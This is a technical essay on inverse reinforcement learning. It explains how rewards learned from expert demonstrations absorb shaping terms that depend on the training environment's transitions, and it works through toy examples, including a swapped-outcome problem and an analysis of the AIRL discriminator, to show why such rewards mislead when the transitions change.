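# How action-dependent rewards learned from demonstrations absorb the training environment's transitions, and why they then mislead

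## Rewards, transitions and shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent does, from an expert's behaviour. It assumes that the expert acts optimally, or nearly so, for that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two uses for IRL: learning a skill from examples, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

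Copying the expert would be enough if the environment never changed. People want the reward because they can optimise it again when the same actions start to have different consequences. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

A reward defined on states and actions can contain a term that depends on how the environment responded to actions during training. The expert behaves exactly the same in that environment with or without the term.

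### The decision problem and the expert

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability T(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

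Rewards come in three forms. A state-only reward r(s) might give a robot a bonus for standing on a certain square. A state-action reward r(s,a) might penalize it for running its motor there. A transition-based reward r(s,a,s′) can also depend on where the robot ends up, so it can give a bonus for a successful move and none for the same attempt when the wheels slip.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards. V*(s) is the highest expected return any policy can reach from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a first and acting optimally from then on. The two are tied together by the Bellman equation:

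Q*(s,a) = E_T[r(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′) | s,a], with V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a).

Here E_T[ · | s,a] is the average over next states, weighted by T. The advantage A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) measures how much worse action a is than the best action in state s. It is zero for the best action and negative for the others.

A perfectly optimal expert turns out to be a poor source of information about rewards. Its choices show which action is best and nothing about the margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point to the extreme case: a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any expert whatever. Much of the field therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, one that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, meaning a payment of λ times the randomness of the action choice. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy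 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the version of IRL built on this expert as the most popular one at the time. With V* and Q* now including the bonus, the maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to a smoothed one,

V*(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a)/λ),

and the soft-optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/λ).

The policy gives every action a nonzero probability. As λ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the best action and the problem reduces to the ordinary one. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), so an action's advantage can be read directly from how often the expert takes it. This makes the expert about as informative for IRL as one could hope for. With λ = 1, an action whose Q* is one unit lower than another's is chosen about 37% as often. Even the best action has a slightly negative advantage here, since its probability is below one.

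### Shaping that cancels

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn, but the added rewards can teach it the wrong behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) examined which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, illustrate the problem with a bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). Their agent earned a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away again, so it learned to keep circling the place where it had started, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

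Klassen's own toy version is a short corridor without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the last step, into the goal, gives 100. If every step towards the goal except the last also gets a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together give (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so an agent can accumulate unlimited reward by moving back and forth.

The safe addition uses a potential Φ(s), which is any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. In the corridor, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give a bonus of 3 for a step forward, but a step back now adds a penalty of 3, so the shuffling agent loses 2 per round trip, as it did under the original reward.

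Why this works in general takes one line of algebra. Follow any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term of each bracket cancels the second term of the next, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, and γ is below 1, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as the trajectory runs on. The shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. (Where an episode can end, the usual convention sets Φ to zero at the terminal state.)

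The agent cannot choose its starting state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes no decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state that shaping lowers any policy's Q-values and values by Φ(s) and leaves its advantages unchanged. They prove the same shift for soft Q-values. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the soft-optimal policy does not change either. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state this result for the soft case as a separate shaping theorem.

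T does not appear in the telescoping sum. The terms cancel along each individual trajectory, so the result holds under the training transitions, under any new transition function T′, and even if the transitions change halfway through an episode. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward by a positive constant, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the MDP. That condition matters a lot in IRL, where the learner has seen one particular T and can rely on it.

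Klassen notes that setting the potential Φ to V* makes the optimal value under the shaped reward zero in every state, "which would make learning easy". Each action's expected immediate reward is then its advantage, so a learner that looks only one step ahead already acts optimally. Designers who shape rewards to speed up learning are, in effect, trying to guess V*.

### Where the transitions enter

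All of this depends on the reward having access to s′. Look again at the Bellman equation: the reward enters only through its average over next states. So long as T stays fixed, one can replace r(s,a,s′) by

r(s,a) = E_T[r(s,a,s′) | s,a]

and every Q-value, every value and every policy stays the same. Cao and colleagues remark that for a fixed MDP the longer form adds no generality, and many IRL methods work with r(s,a) from the start. Apply the replacement to a shaped reward and the shaping turns into

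γE_T[Φ(s′) | s,a] − Φ(s).

The absorbed term is the expected shaping under the training transitions, once it has become part of a learned r(s,a). It is a function of state and action, but it depends on the training transitions T. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the deterministic version, γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T(s,a) is the next state.

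For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in a state with potential 4. Moving right succeeds with probability 0.8 and leads to a state with potential 10; otherwise the agent stays put. The shaping term is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 on success and 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 on failure, so it averages 3.92. If the real reward for trying to move right is −1, the learned table may hold 2.92 for this state and action. A reader can't tell from 2.92 alone that the task contributes −1 or that the remaining 3.92 depends on a success rate of 80%.

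Replacing transition-based rewards with their average under T loses information. A state-action pair with five possible successors has five transition-based rewards, but their average is a single number. Skalse and colleagues show that the Q-function determines a transition-based reward only up to changes that preserve this average. For example, raising the reward for one successor and lowering it for another changes no Q-value if the average stays the same.

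The shaping terms no longer cancel along a single trajectory, because each step adds γ times the expected potential of the next state under T, while the following step, once discounted, subtracts γ times the potential of the state the agent actually reached. The two match only on average, and only if the environment draws its next states from T. In the example, a successful move right adds 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92, and the next step takes away 0.9 × 10 = 9. Failures make up the difference if they occur one time in five. Under the training transitions, the expected total is therefore still −Φ(s₀) and the optimal policy is unchanged, but neither is guaranteed under other transitions.

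### What one policy leaves open

To see whether the learner could detect such a term in a reward, suppose conditions are ideal, so that the expert is exactly soft-optimal and the learner watches it forever, seeing every action infinitely often in every state. Cao and colleagues point out that the learner can then recover both the policy π(a|s) and the transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) by simple counting. If the learner also knows γ and λ, only the reward remains unknown.

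Their Theorem 1 describes exactly what remains unknown. Take the observed policy π, with every probability positive, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE_T[v(s′) | s,a] + v(s)

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function. It is the only state-action reward that has both.

For a state-action reward f, the log-policy formula above is λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE_T[V*(s′) | s,a] − V*(s). Solving for f gives the theorem's formula with v = V*, so any reward that produces π must have this form. The converse requires showing that if f is built from an arbitrary v using that formula, then v solves the smoothed Bellman equation. In that case, the sum f(s,a) + γE_T[v(s′) | s,a] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, exponentiating and summing over actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the action probabilities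 sum to 1. Taking λ times the logarithm then returns v(s).

Cao and colleagues then rule out a second solution by bounding the gap between the true soft value and v. They show that the smallest gap in any state is at least γ times a weighted average of gaps, and therefore at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest gap must be zero or more. A matching argument shows that the largest gap must be zero or less, so the gap is zero in every state.

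With n states and k actions, a state-action reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n = |S| free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. For example, a problem with 50 states and 4 actions has 200 unknown rewards but only 150 independent probabilities. More demonstrations improve the estimates of those probabilities, but they don't determine the remaining 50 numbers.

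These free numbers are the potential in another guise. Write r for the expert's true state-action reward and V* for its soft value function, and substitute λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE_T[V*(s′) | s,a] − V*(s) into the theorem's formula. The result is

f(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[V*(s′) − v(s′) | s,a] − (V*(s) − v(s)),

which is the true reward plus an absorbed term with Φ = V* − v. Equivalently, v = V* − Φ, the same shift in value that shaping produces. Choosing v = V* gives Φ = 0 and the true reward. Choosing v = 0 gives Φ = V*, the case of complete absorption, and the learned reward is then λ log π(a|s), the advantage under the training transitions.

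The second choice is less unusual than it may look. Cao and colleagues observe that a common maximum-entropy formulation of IRL assumes that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. In their framework, this amounts to assuming a constant value function, as if the expert were myopic. Using a constant v instead of v = 0 only adds a constant to every reward, so making this assumption about a far-sighted expert unintentionally puts nearly all of V* into the reward.

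One of the n free numbers is harmless in a problem that never ends. If Φ is the same number c in every state, the absorbed term is (γ − 1)c everywhere, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the resulting policy unchanged whatever the transitions are. With a single state, this constant is the only ambiguity. The other n − 1 numbers set the differences in potential between states, and T can enter the reward through these differences.

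Published results differ slightly on how large this family is. Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines a transition-based reward up to potential-based shaping combined with changes that preserve the reward's average under T. In an appendix on rewards that depend only on (s,a), they drop the average-preserving changes, since such a reward has no next state to vary, and conclude that in most MDPs only some potentials remain available. This looks like an undercount when transitions are random. Shaping with any Φ brings s′ into the reward, and averaging over s′ under T then returns it to a function of (s,a). Both steps preserve the soft-optimal policy, so every Φ is available, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' n free numbers.

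The claim by Adamczyk and colleagues that only additions of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserve the soft-optimal policy needs a similar correction. For a fixed T, the claim is correct if additions need to have this form only on average over next states, but too strict if they must have it for every transition.

If the expert is strictly optimal, the reward is even more ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues show that one may then also change the rewards of the actions the expert rejects, as long as none of them becomes as good as the best action. With a soft-optimal expert, known transitions and unlimited data, only the ambiguity about Φ remains. Even perfect knowledge of the policy in one environment cannot determine Φ, because every Φ yields that same policy there. An IRL algorithm still has to return a reward with some Φ, and which Φ it returns depends on its designer's assumptions. Demonstrations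 from a second environment can narrow the choice, since the same reward must then explain the expert's behaviour under both sets of transitions.

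## One choice whose outcomes are swapped

As long as the transitions stay the same as in training, it makes no difference which Φ an IRL algorithm returns. A problem with three states and one decision shows what happens when the transitions change.

An agent starts in S and picks one of two actions. Action a1 leads to G, where the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. Action a2 leads to B, where it receives 0 forever. Both actions give a reward of 0 in S. With γ = 0.9, G is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and B is worth 0. The agent takes one step to reach G, so S is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The expert takes a1 because its return would be 9 lower with a2.

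Suppose the learned reward contains an absorbed term with Φ = cV*, where c measures the strength of the absorption. At c = 0 the learned reward is the true one, and at c = 1, the value that the unrestricted algorithm of Fu and colleagues reaches, absorption is complete. The demonstrations are consistent with any value of c. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that Φ is arbitrary for rewards on states and actions.

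The potentials are 9c at S, 10c at G and 0 at B, so the learned rewards are:

- for a1 in S, 0 + 0.9 × 10c − 9c = 0
- for a2 in S, 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9c = −9c
- in G, 1 + 0.9 × 10c − 10c = 1 − c
- in B, 0

Under the training transitions, G is now worth 10 − 10c, so a1 is worth 0.9 × (10 − 10c) = 9 − 9c and a2 is worth −9c. For every c, a1 is worth 9 more than a2.

If the outcomes are swapped, a1 leads to B and a2 leads to G. The task has not changed, so the agent should now take a2 and earn 9. But under the learned reward, a1 is worth 0, while a2 gives −9c immediately and then 0.9 × (10 − 10c), for a total of 9 − 18c. When c exceeds 1/2, that total is negative, so the agent takes a1 and ends up in B.

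| c | a1, before the swap | a2, before | a1, after the swap | a2, after | Choice after the swap | True return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | a2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | −2.25 | 0 | 4.5 | a2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0 or 9 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | −6.75 | 0 | −4.5 | a1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0 | −9 | a1 | 9 |

At c = 1 the learned reward is 0 in both G and B, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. Only a penalty of 9 for taking a2 remains. That penalty was correct when a2 led to B, but it still makes the agent avoid a2 after the swap, when a2 leads to G.

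The threshold of 1/2 doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a1 beats a2 by Δ in training, only because it leads to a better state. Absorption reduces the benefit of reaching that state to (1 − c)Δ and turns the remaining cΔ into a penalty on a2. After the swap, a2 gets the benefit but keeps the penalty, so its lead over a1 is (1 − c)Δ − cΔ = (1 − 2c)Δ. A soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities change gradually as c passes the threshold. With λ = 1 and the table above, it picks a2 half the time at c = 1/2 and about once in 8,000 tries at c = 1.

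### The residual

The same calculation works for any true reward r(s,a), any potential Φ and any new transition function T′. The learned reward is

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s).

Add and subtract γE_T′[Φ(s′)|s,a], the discounted expected potential under the new transitions:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γE_T′[Φ(s′)|s,a] − Φ(s)) + δ(s,a),

where

δ(s,a) = γE_T[Φ(s′)|s,a] − γE_T′[Φ(s′)|s,a].

The term in parentheses is ordinary expected shaping under the new transitions T′. It lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best. Under T′, optimising r̂ therefore gives the same policy as optimising r + δ, which means the residual δ acts as a real reward that nobody intended.

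Before the swap, a1 led to a potential of 10c. It now leads to a potential of 0, so δ(S,a1) = 0.9 × 10c = 9c. The two potentials are reversed for a2, so δ(S,a2) = −9c. Transitions from G and B are unchanged, so δ is 0 there. Under r + δ, a1 is worth 9c + 0 and a2 is worth −9c + 9, so the value of a2 minus that of a1 is 9 − 18c, as before. Both values exceed those in the table by 9c, which is Φ(S).

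Absorbing V* is especially unhelpful because of the sign of δ. The residual raises the reward for actions whose expected potential has fallen and lowers it for actions whose expected potential has risen. If Φ is a positive multiple of V*, this means raising the reward for actions that lead to worse states than before, as judged by the states' old values, and lowering it for actions that lead to better ones.

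In the deterministic version of this argument, Fu and colleagues write that if r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s) and the new next state T′(s,a) differs from T(s,a), then r̂ is no longer a shaped version of r in the new environment. An appendix to their paper contains a similar swap, without discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b to B, and the agent then returns to S, earning +1 on the way back from A and −1 on the way back from B. Shaping with potentials of 0, 1 and −1 at S, A and B moves these rewards to the choice at S, so that a earns +1, b earns −1 and the return trips earn 0. After the outcomes are swapped, the agent keeps choosing a indefinitely, which now takes it to B and loses 1 on every round trip. The residual is 2 for a and −2 for b. Multiplying all three potentials by c makes a round trip after the swap earn 2c − 1 with a and 1 − 2c with b under the learned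 reward, so the choice again turns wrong at c = 1/2.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, start from the same deterministic formula and try to fix the problem by changing what the reward takes as input. A reward can contain γΦ(T(s,a)) only if its inputs help to predict the next state, so they encode states and actions with as little information about s′ as possible. An encoding with no information about s′ would fail in the three-state problem. Because G always leads to G and B always leads to B, it could not tell the two apart, and the true reward depends on that difference. Luo and colleagues avoid this extreme by also training the encoders to separate expert data from other data, which leaves a compromise between the two aims.

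### A swap that happens only sometimes

Complete swaps are rare, so let each action lead to the other's destination with probability p. The true lead of a1 over a2 is then 9(1 − 2p). The residuals are 9cp for a1 and −9cp for a2, which brings the learned lead to

9(1 − 2p) + 18cp = 9 − 18p(1 − c).

The agent should switch to a2 when p passes 1/2. With c between 0 and 1/2, it instead switches at p = 1/(2(1 − c)). For c = 0.25 this threshold is 2/3, so at p = 0.6 the agent still takes a1, which has a true return of 3.6, even though a2 has a true return of 5.4. With c between 1/2 and 1, it never switches. At c = 1 the formula no longer depends on p, and a1 leads by 9 at every p.

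A positive c is harmless here for small changes, because a1 is still the right action and the residual only makes it look better. A negative c produces the opposite error. With c = −49, the agent abandons a1 as soon as p exceeds 1%, even though a1 still leads to G almost every time. An algorithm seems unlikely to return c = −49, but the demonstrations don't rule it out.

### When the residual is harmless

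The residual δ is zero if Φ is constant. It is also zero for any action whose expected potential stays the same when the transitions change, even if the action now leads to a different state. The one-line argument of Fu and colleagues is therefore slightly too strong. In a deterministic environment, a different next state is necessary for a nonzero residual but not sufficient.

A nonzero residual can cancel too. Suppose some potential Ψ satisfies

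δ(s,a) = γE_T′[Ψ(s′)|s,a] − Ψ(s)

for every state and action. Then δ is itself expected shaping under the new transitions and leaves the policy alone. The swap fails this test. G and B keep their transitions and have δ = 0, which gives (γ − 1)Ψ = 0 and hence Ψ = 0 in both. In S, each action leads to one of these two states, so δ would have to equal −Ψ(S) for both actions. But the residuals are 9c and −9c, which agree only if c = 0.

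*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the related question of when a reward that fits experts in two environments will also work in a third. The two experts may leave the reward ambiguous even when every reward that fits them gives an optimal policy in the third environment. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this, so if the condition fails, some reward that fits both experts leads to a suboptimal policy there.

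A residual that fails the shaping test may still be too small to reverse a preference, as with any c between 0 and 1/2 in the full swap. Let ε be the largest absolute value of δ. Adding δ to the reward changes each optimal Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so it changes the gap between any two actions by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If the best action under T′ leads by more than that in every state, the agent is guaranteed to keep choosing it. In the swap, ε is 9c and the bound is 180c, which is below the true gap of 9 only for c < 0.05. The guarantee is very cautious here because the bound allows for a residual on every step, while this agent meets one only in S.

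If the residual δ is the same for all actions in a state, it favours none of them and does not affect the choice made there. But it changes the state's value, so it can change earlier choices that lead to that state.

Suppose instead that S has its original outcomes and a third action, a3, which leads to a state M that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. M is worth 5, so a3 is worth 4.5 in training and a1 is still best. The new transitions differ only in G, where every action now gives a reward of 1 and then moves the agent to B. The true value of a1 falls to 0.9, so the agent should take a3. The residual in G is 0.9 × 10c = 9c for every action, so it doesn't change what the agent does in G, but it raises the apparent value of a1 from 0.9 to 0.9 + 8.1c. When c exceeds 4/9, the agent in S prefers a1 to a3 and loses 3.6 in value.

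Equal residuals are safe if they have the same value in every state of a problem that never ends. They are also safe in a starting state that no choice can lead back to.

### Keeping the next state in the reward

The problem comes from averaging the shaping over s′ under the old transitions, and it disappears if the shaping remains a function of (s,a,s′). The move from S to G then has a reward of 0.9 × 10c − 9c = 0 and the move from S to B has a reward of −9c, whichever action causes the move. After the swap, a1 is worth −9c and a2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × (10 − 10c) = 9 − 9c, so a2 is better by 9, the same margin a1 had before the swap.

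This follows from the same telescoping sum, which holds under any transitions, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also notes. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state in the same way exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping and a positive rescaling.

This protects against new transitions but not against a new discount factor. In an example by Skalse and Abate, the agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. A potential of X at s₁ adds γX to the reward for entering s₁ and subtracts X from the reward for leaving it. These cancel when the agent discounts by γ, the factor used for shaping. With a new discount factor γ₂, they add (γ − γ₂)X to the return of the detour. If X = 10, lowering the factor from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the detour look better by 1.

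The protection also depends on the reward having the form r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If r(s,a,s′) is instead a free table of values, the demonstrations don't constrain the entry for a1 leading to B, because that transition never occurred in training. If that entry happens to be 20 and all the others are correct, the agent takes a1 after the swap.

Skalse and Abate show that when a reward may depend on the next state, two rewards can both fit the expert and still be the largest possible distance apart under T′, however slightly T′ differs from T. Their example is a slippery grid, where moving right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal. On a grid without slipping, the first reward makes moving right worth 1 and the second makes it worth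 −1. A reward on (s,a) has only one value for each state and action, so it has no separate outcome values to trade off in this way.

### Recomputing the expectation

Another option is to keep the reward on states and actions but store the potential separately, and work out its expectation afresh whenever the transitions change. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, build a reward of this kind,

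R̂(s,a,T) = R(s,a) + γE_T[φ(s′)|s,a] − φ(s),

with the expectation taken from a learned transition model. Their purpose is to cope with noisy environments, where one observed next state is a poor guide to what an action usually does. They prove that R̂ and R have the same soft-optimal policy under all transitions, using the familiar shift of soft Q-values by φ(s). The proof needs the expectation to use the transitions in force. In an appendix they restate the theorem with R̂(s,a) in place of R̂(s,a,T), and if one read that as a fixed table the swap would be a counterexample.

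If R is the true reward and φ = cV*, recomputing the shaped reward after the swap gives −9c for a1 and 0.9 × 10c − 9c = 0 for a2. Adding the discounted later rewards makes a1 worth −9c and a2 worth 9 − 9c, so the gap stays 9.

An imperfect transition model brings back some of the residual. Zhan and colleagues bound the reward error by γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max, where |S| is the number of states, ε is the model error and R_max is the largest reward. Their proof compares two rewards built from the same value function V under different transitions, and the difference is, up to sign, δ with V in place of Φ. If the model has the swap completely backwards (ε = 1), the bound is 9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 27, and the actual error is 9. They assume that the model error is small on average over the states visited, but the bound covers every state and action. A model could easily be accurate on average and wrong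 about an action that is rare in the training data.

Their experiments add random disturbances to simulated robots and test each method in the kind of environment it trained in. On a two-legged walker with 100 expert trajectories, their method scores 3,311, while the algorithm of Fu and colleagues scores 1,741 even with ten times as many training steps. This is decent evidence that the expectation helps under noise, but they don't test transfer, since they never reuse a learned reward after changing the transitions.

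Such reuse is also difficult because the demonstrations constrain only the sum of R and the shaping. Suppose the learner's R(s,a) has absorbed cV* and its φ holds the other (1 − c)V*. In training the sum is the advantage for every c, so the demonstrations don't determine c. After the swap, recomputing the expectation corrects the part in φ but not the part in R, and a2 again leads a1 by 9 − 18c.

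## Random decision problems where the learned reward is the advantage

The demonstrations don't determine the strength c of the absorption, but an IRL algorithm has to return some reward. The algorithm of Fu and colleagues, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), ends up at c = 1 in its simplest form. It borrows the idea of a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces samples and a second model learns to tell them apart from real data. In AIRL the samples are the actions of a policy π and the real data are the expert's demonstrations. The second model, called the discriminator, is

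D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

D(s,a) estimates the probability that the expert, rather than the policy, produced the pair (s,a). Training changes f, while π(a|s) comes directly from the current policy. An earlier proposal compared whole trajectories in this way. Fu and colleagues found that it learned very poorly because its estimates varied too much, so they compare single steps.

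One round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records what it does.
2. Logistic regression adjusts f so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Each step of the policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Any standard reinforcement learning method improves the policy on that reward.

Substituting the formula for D into the reward in step 3 gives f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so step 4 moves the policy towards the soft-optimal policy for f, with λ = 1.

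Take a state with two actions, where the expert chooses the first 80% of the time and the policy still picks at random. If both visit the state equally often, the best discriminator outputs the expert's share of the samples for each action, which is 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for the first and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for the second. Solving for f gives log 0.8 and log 0.2. The policy's rewards are then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so it shifts towards the first action. Once it also chooses that action 80% of the time, both rewards are zero and D is 1/2 for both actions. The values of f are still log 0.8 and log 0.2. (If the expert and the policy visit the state at different rates, the best f also contains the logarithm of the ratio of their visits, but this term disappears when the two policies match.)

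The same holds in general. Training reaches its optimum when π equals the expert's policy π_E. The discriminator then can't do better than 1/2, so exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), and

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s),

which is the soft advantage under the training transitions.

AIRL learns this particular reward because of the form of its discriminator. The theorem of Cao and colleagues leaves one free number v(s) per state. At AIRL's optimum, exp f(s,a) is a probability distribution over actions, so it sums to 1 in every state. This gives one equation per state, which is enough to determine every v(s). The solution is v = 0, though nothing in the expert's behaviour supports these equations.

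Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call log π_E a "pseudo-reward" and note that one can estimate it either with adversarial IRL or by training a classifier to predict the expert's actions. So with unlimited data, the simplest form of AIRL learns only what a good imitation of the expert would also contain.

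### Why the old policy stays optimal

Take r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) as the reward and let T′ be any transition function. The smoothed Bellman equation is

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(log π_E(a|s) + γE_T′[V(s′)|s,a]).

Setting V = 0 in every state makes the right-hand side log Σₐ π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so V = 0 is a solution, and Cao and colleagues show with a bounding argument that it is the only one. Then Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), and the soft-optimal policy exp(Q − V) is π_E. Van der Laan and colleagues check this for the training transitions, but the same calculation works for any others, so the expert's old policy is soft-optimal for this reward under every transition function and discount factor.

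A second proof makes the reason more visible. The agent's objective, reward plus entropy bonus, is the expected discounted sum of

log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s).

Averaged over the agent's own actions in a state, this is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_E, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The divergence is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The agent therefore receives a penalty in any state where it departs from the expert's old action probabilities, and it can avoid every penalty by matching them. The transitions affect which states it visits, but the most it can get in any state is exactly zero, so no state is better than another and optimising this reward amounts to imitating the expert.

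In the three-state problem, log π_E in S is about 0 for a1 and −9 for a2. These are the learned rewards at c = 1, so a1's reward is about 9 higher than a2's both before and after the swap.

This lead is correct before the swap because, as van der Laan and colleagues prove, log π_E gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the transitions and the discount factor are those of training. They warn that this generally fails when either changes.

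The pseudo-reward correctly handles one kind of change, the removal of an action. Suppose an expert at a fork takes road X 90% of the time and road Y otherwise, and on road X crosses a bridge 99% of the time. If the bridge action is removed, the best remaining reward on road X is log 0.01 = −4.6. With γ = 0.9, road X then has value log 0.9 − 0.9 × 4.6 = −4.2 at the fork, compared with log 0.1 = −2.3 for road Y, so the agent takes road Y about 88% of the time. This is correct because shaping still cancels when the remaining actions keep their old transitions.

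But we can also describe the closed bridge as a change in transitions, in which the action is still available but leaves the agent where it is. Then log π_E makes the agent take road X 90% of the time, as before, and try to cross the closed bridge 99% of the time once it gets there. Only the first description leads to a sensible policy, although both describe the same physical event.

Van der Laan and colleagues say their method can also estimate the value achieved by an agent that maximises log π_E in an environment with new, known transitions. If the available actions and the entropy weight are unchanged, that agent follows the expert's original policy. The estimate may be statistically sound, but it doesn't predict how someone with the expert's actual goals would adapt to the new transitions.

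### The same result without the entropy bonus

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove a counterpart for ordinary optimal agents in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that if the highest reward in every state is 0, the optimal policies are exactly those that always take an action with the highest immediate reward.

The proof is short. No reward is positive, so no return can be positive. Every state has an action with reward 0, so an agent that always picks such an action gets a return of 0. Hence V* = 0 everywhere, and

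Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)|s,a] = r(s,a).

The ordinary advantage A* satisfies this condition by definition. Knox and colleagues conclude that using A* as a reward preserves the optimal policies of the task it came from. They apply the theorem within one environment, but the expectation is over values that are all zero, so the result doesn't depend on the transitions. The optimal policies for A* under T′ are therefore still those of the original task.

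Neither proof covers the case where someone learns log π_E from a soft-optimal expert and then optimises it without an entropy bonus. The highest reward in each state is then below 0 and varies from state to state. It is close to 0 where the expert almost always chose the same action, but log 1/4 = −1.39 where the expert chose evenly among four actions. Under new transitions, the agent may therefore leave the expert's policy to reach states where the expert was more decisive, which has little to do with the task. If the reward is λ log π_E with a small λ, the differences between states shrink and the agent comes close to copying the expert again.

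### A separate term for the shaping

Fu and colleagues were aware that the advantage transfers badly, and changed the discriminator to deal with it. In the revised AIRL, f also takes the next state as input and consists of two learned parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

h is meant to absorb the shaping, so that one can discard h after training and transfer only g. Fu and colleagues prove that if g depends only on the state, g equals the true reward and h equals V*, each up to a constant, when the true reward is also state-only, the transitions are deterministic and the states are sufficiently connected.

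If g may depend on the action, h gives no such protection. Let the transitions be deterministic, so that s′ = T(s,a), and choose any potential Φ. Replace g(s,a) by g(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), and replace h by h − Φ. The new f is

g(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s) + γh(s′) − γΦ(s′) − h(s) + Φ(s).

Since s′ is T(s,a), all the terms in Φ cancel and f is unchanged. The discriminator then gives the same output on every observable step and the policy receives the same rewards, so the right split can't be identified from any amount of training data.

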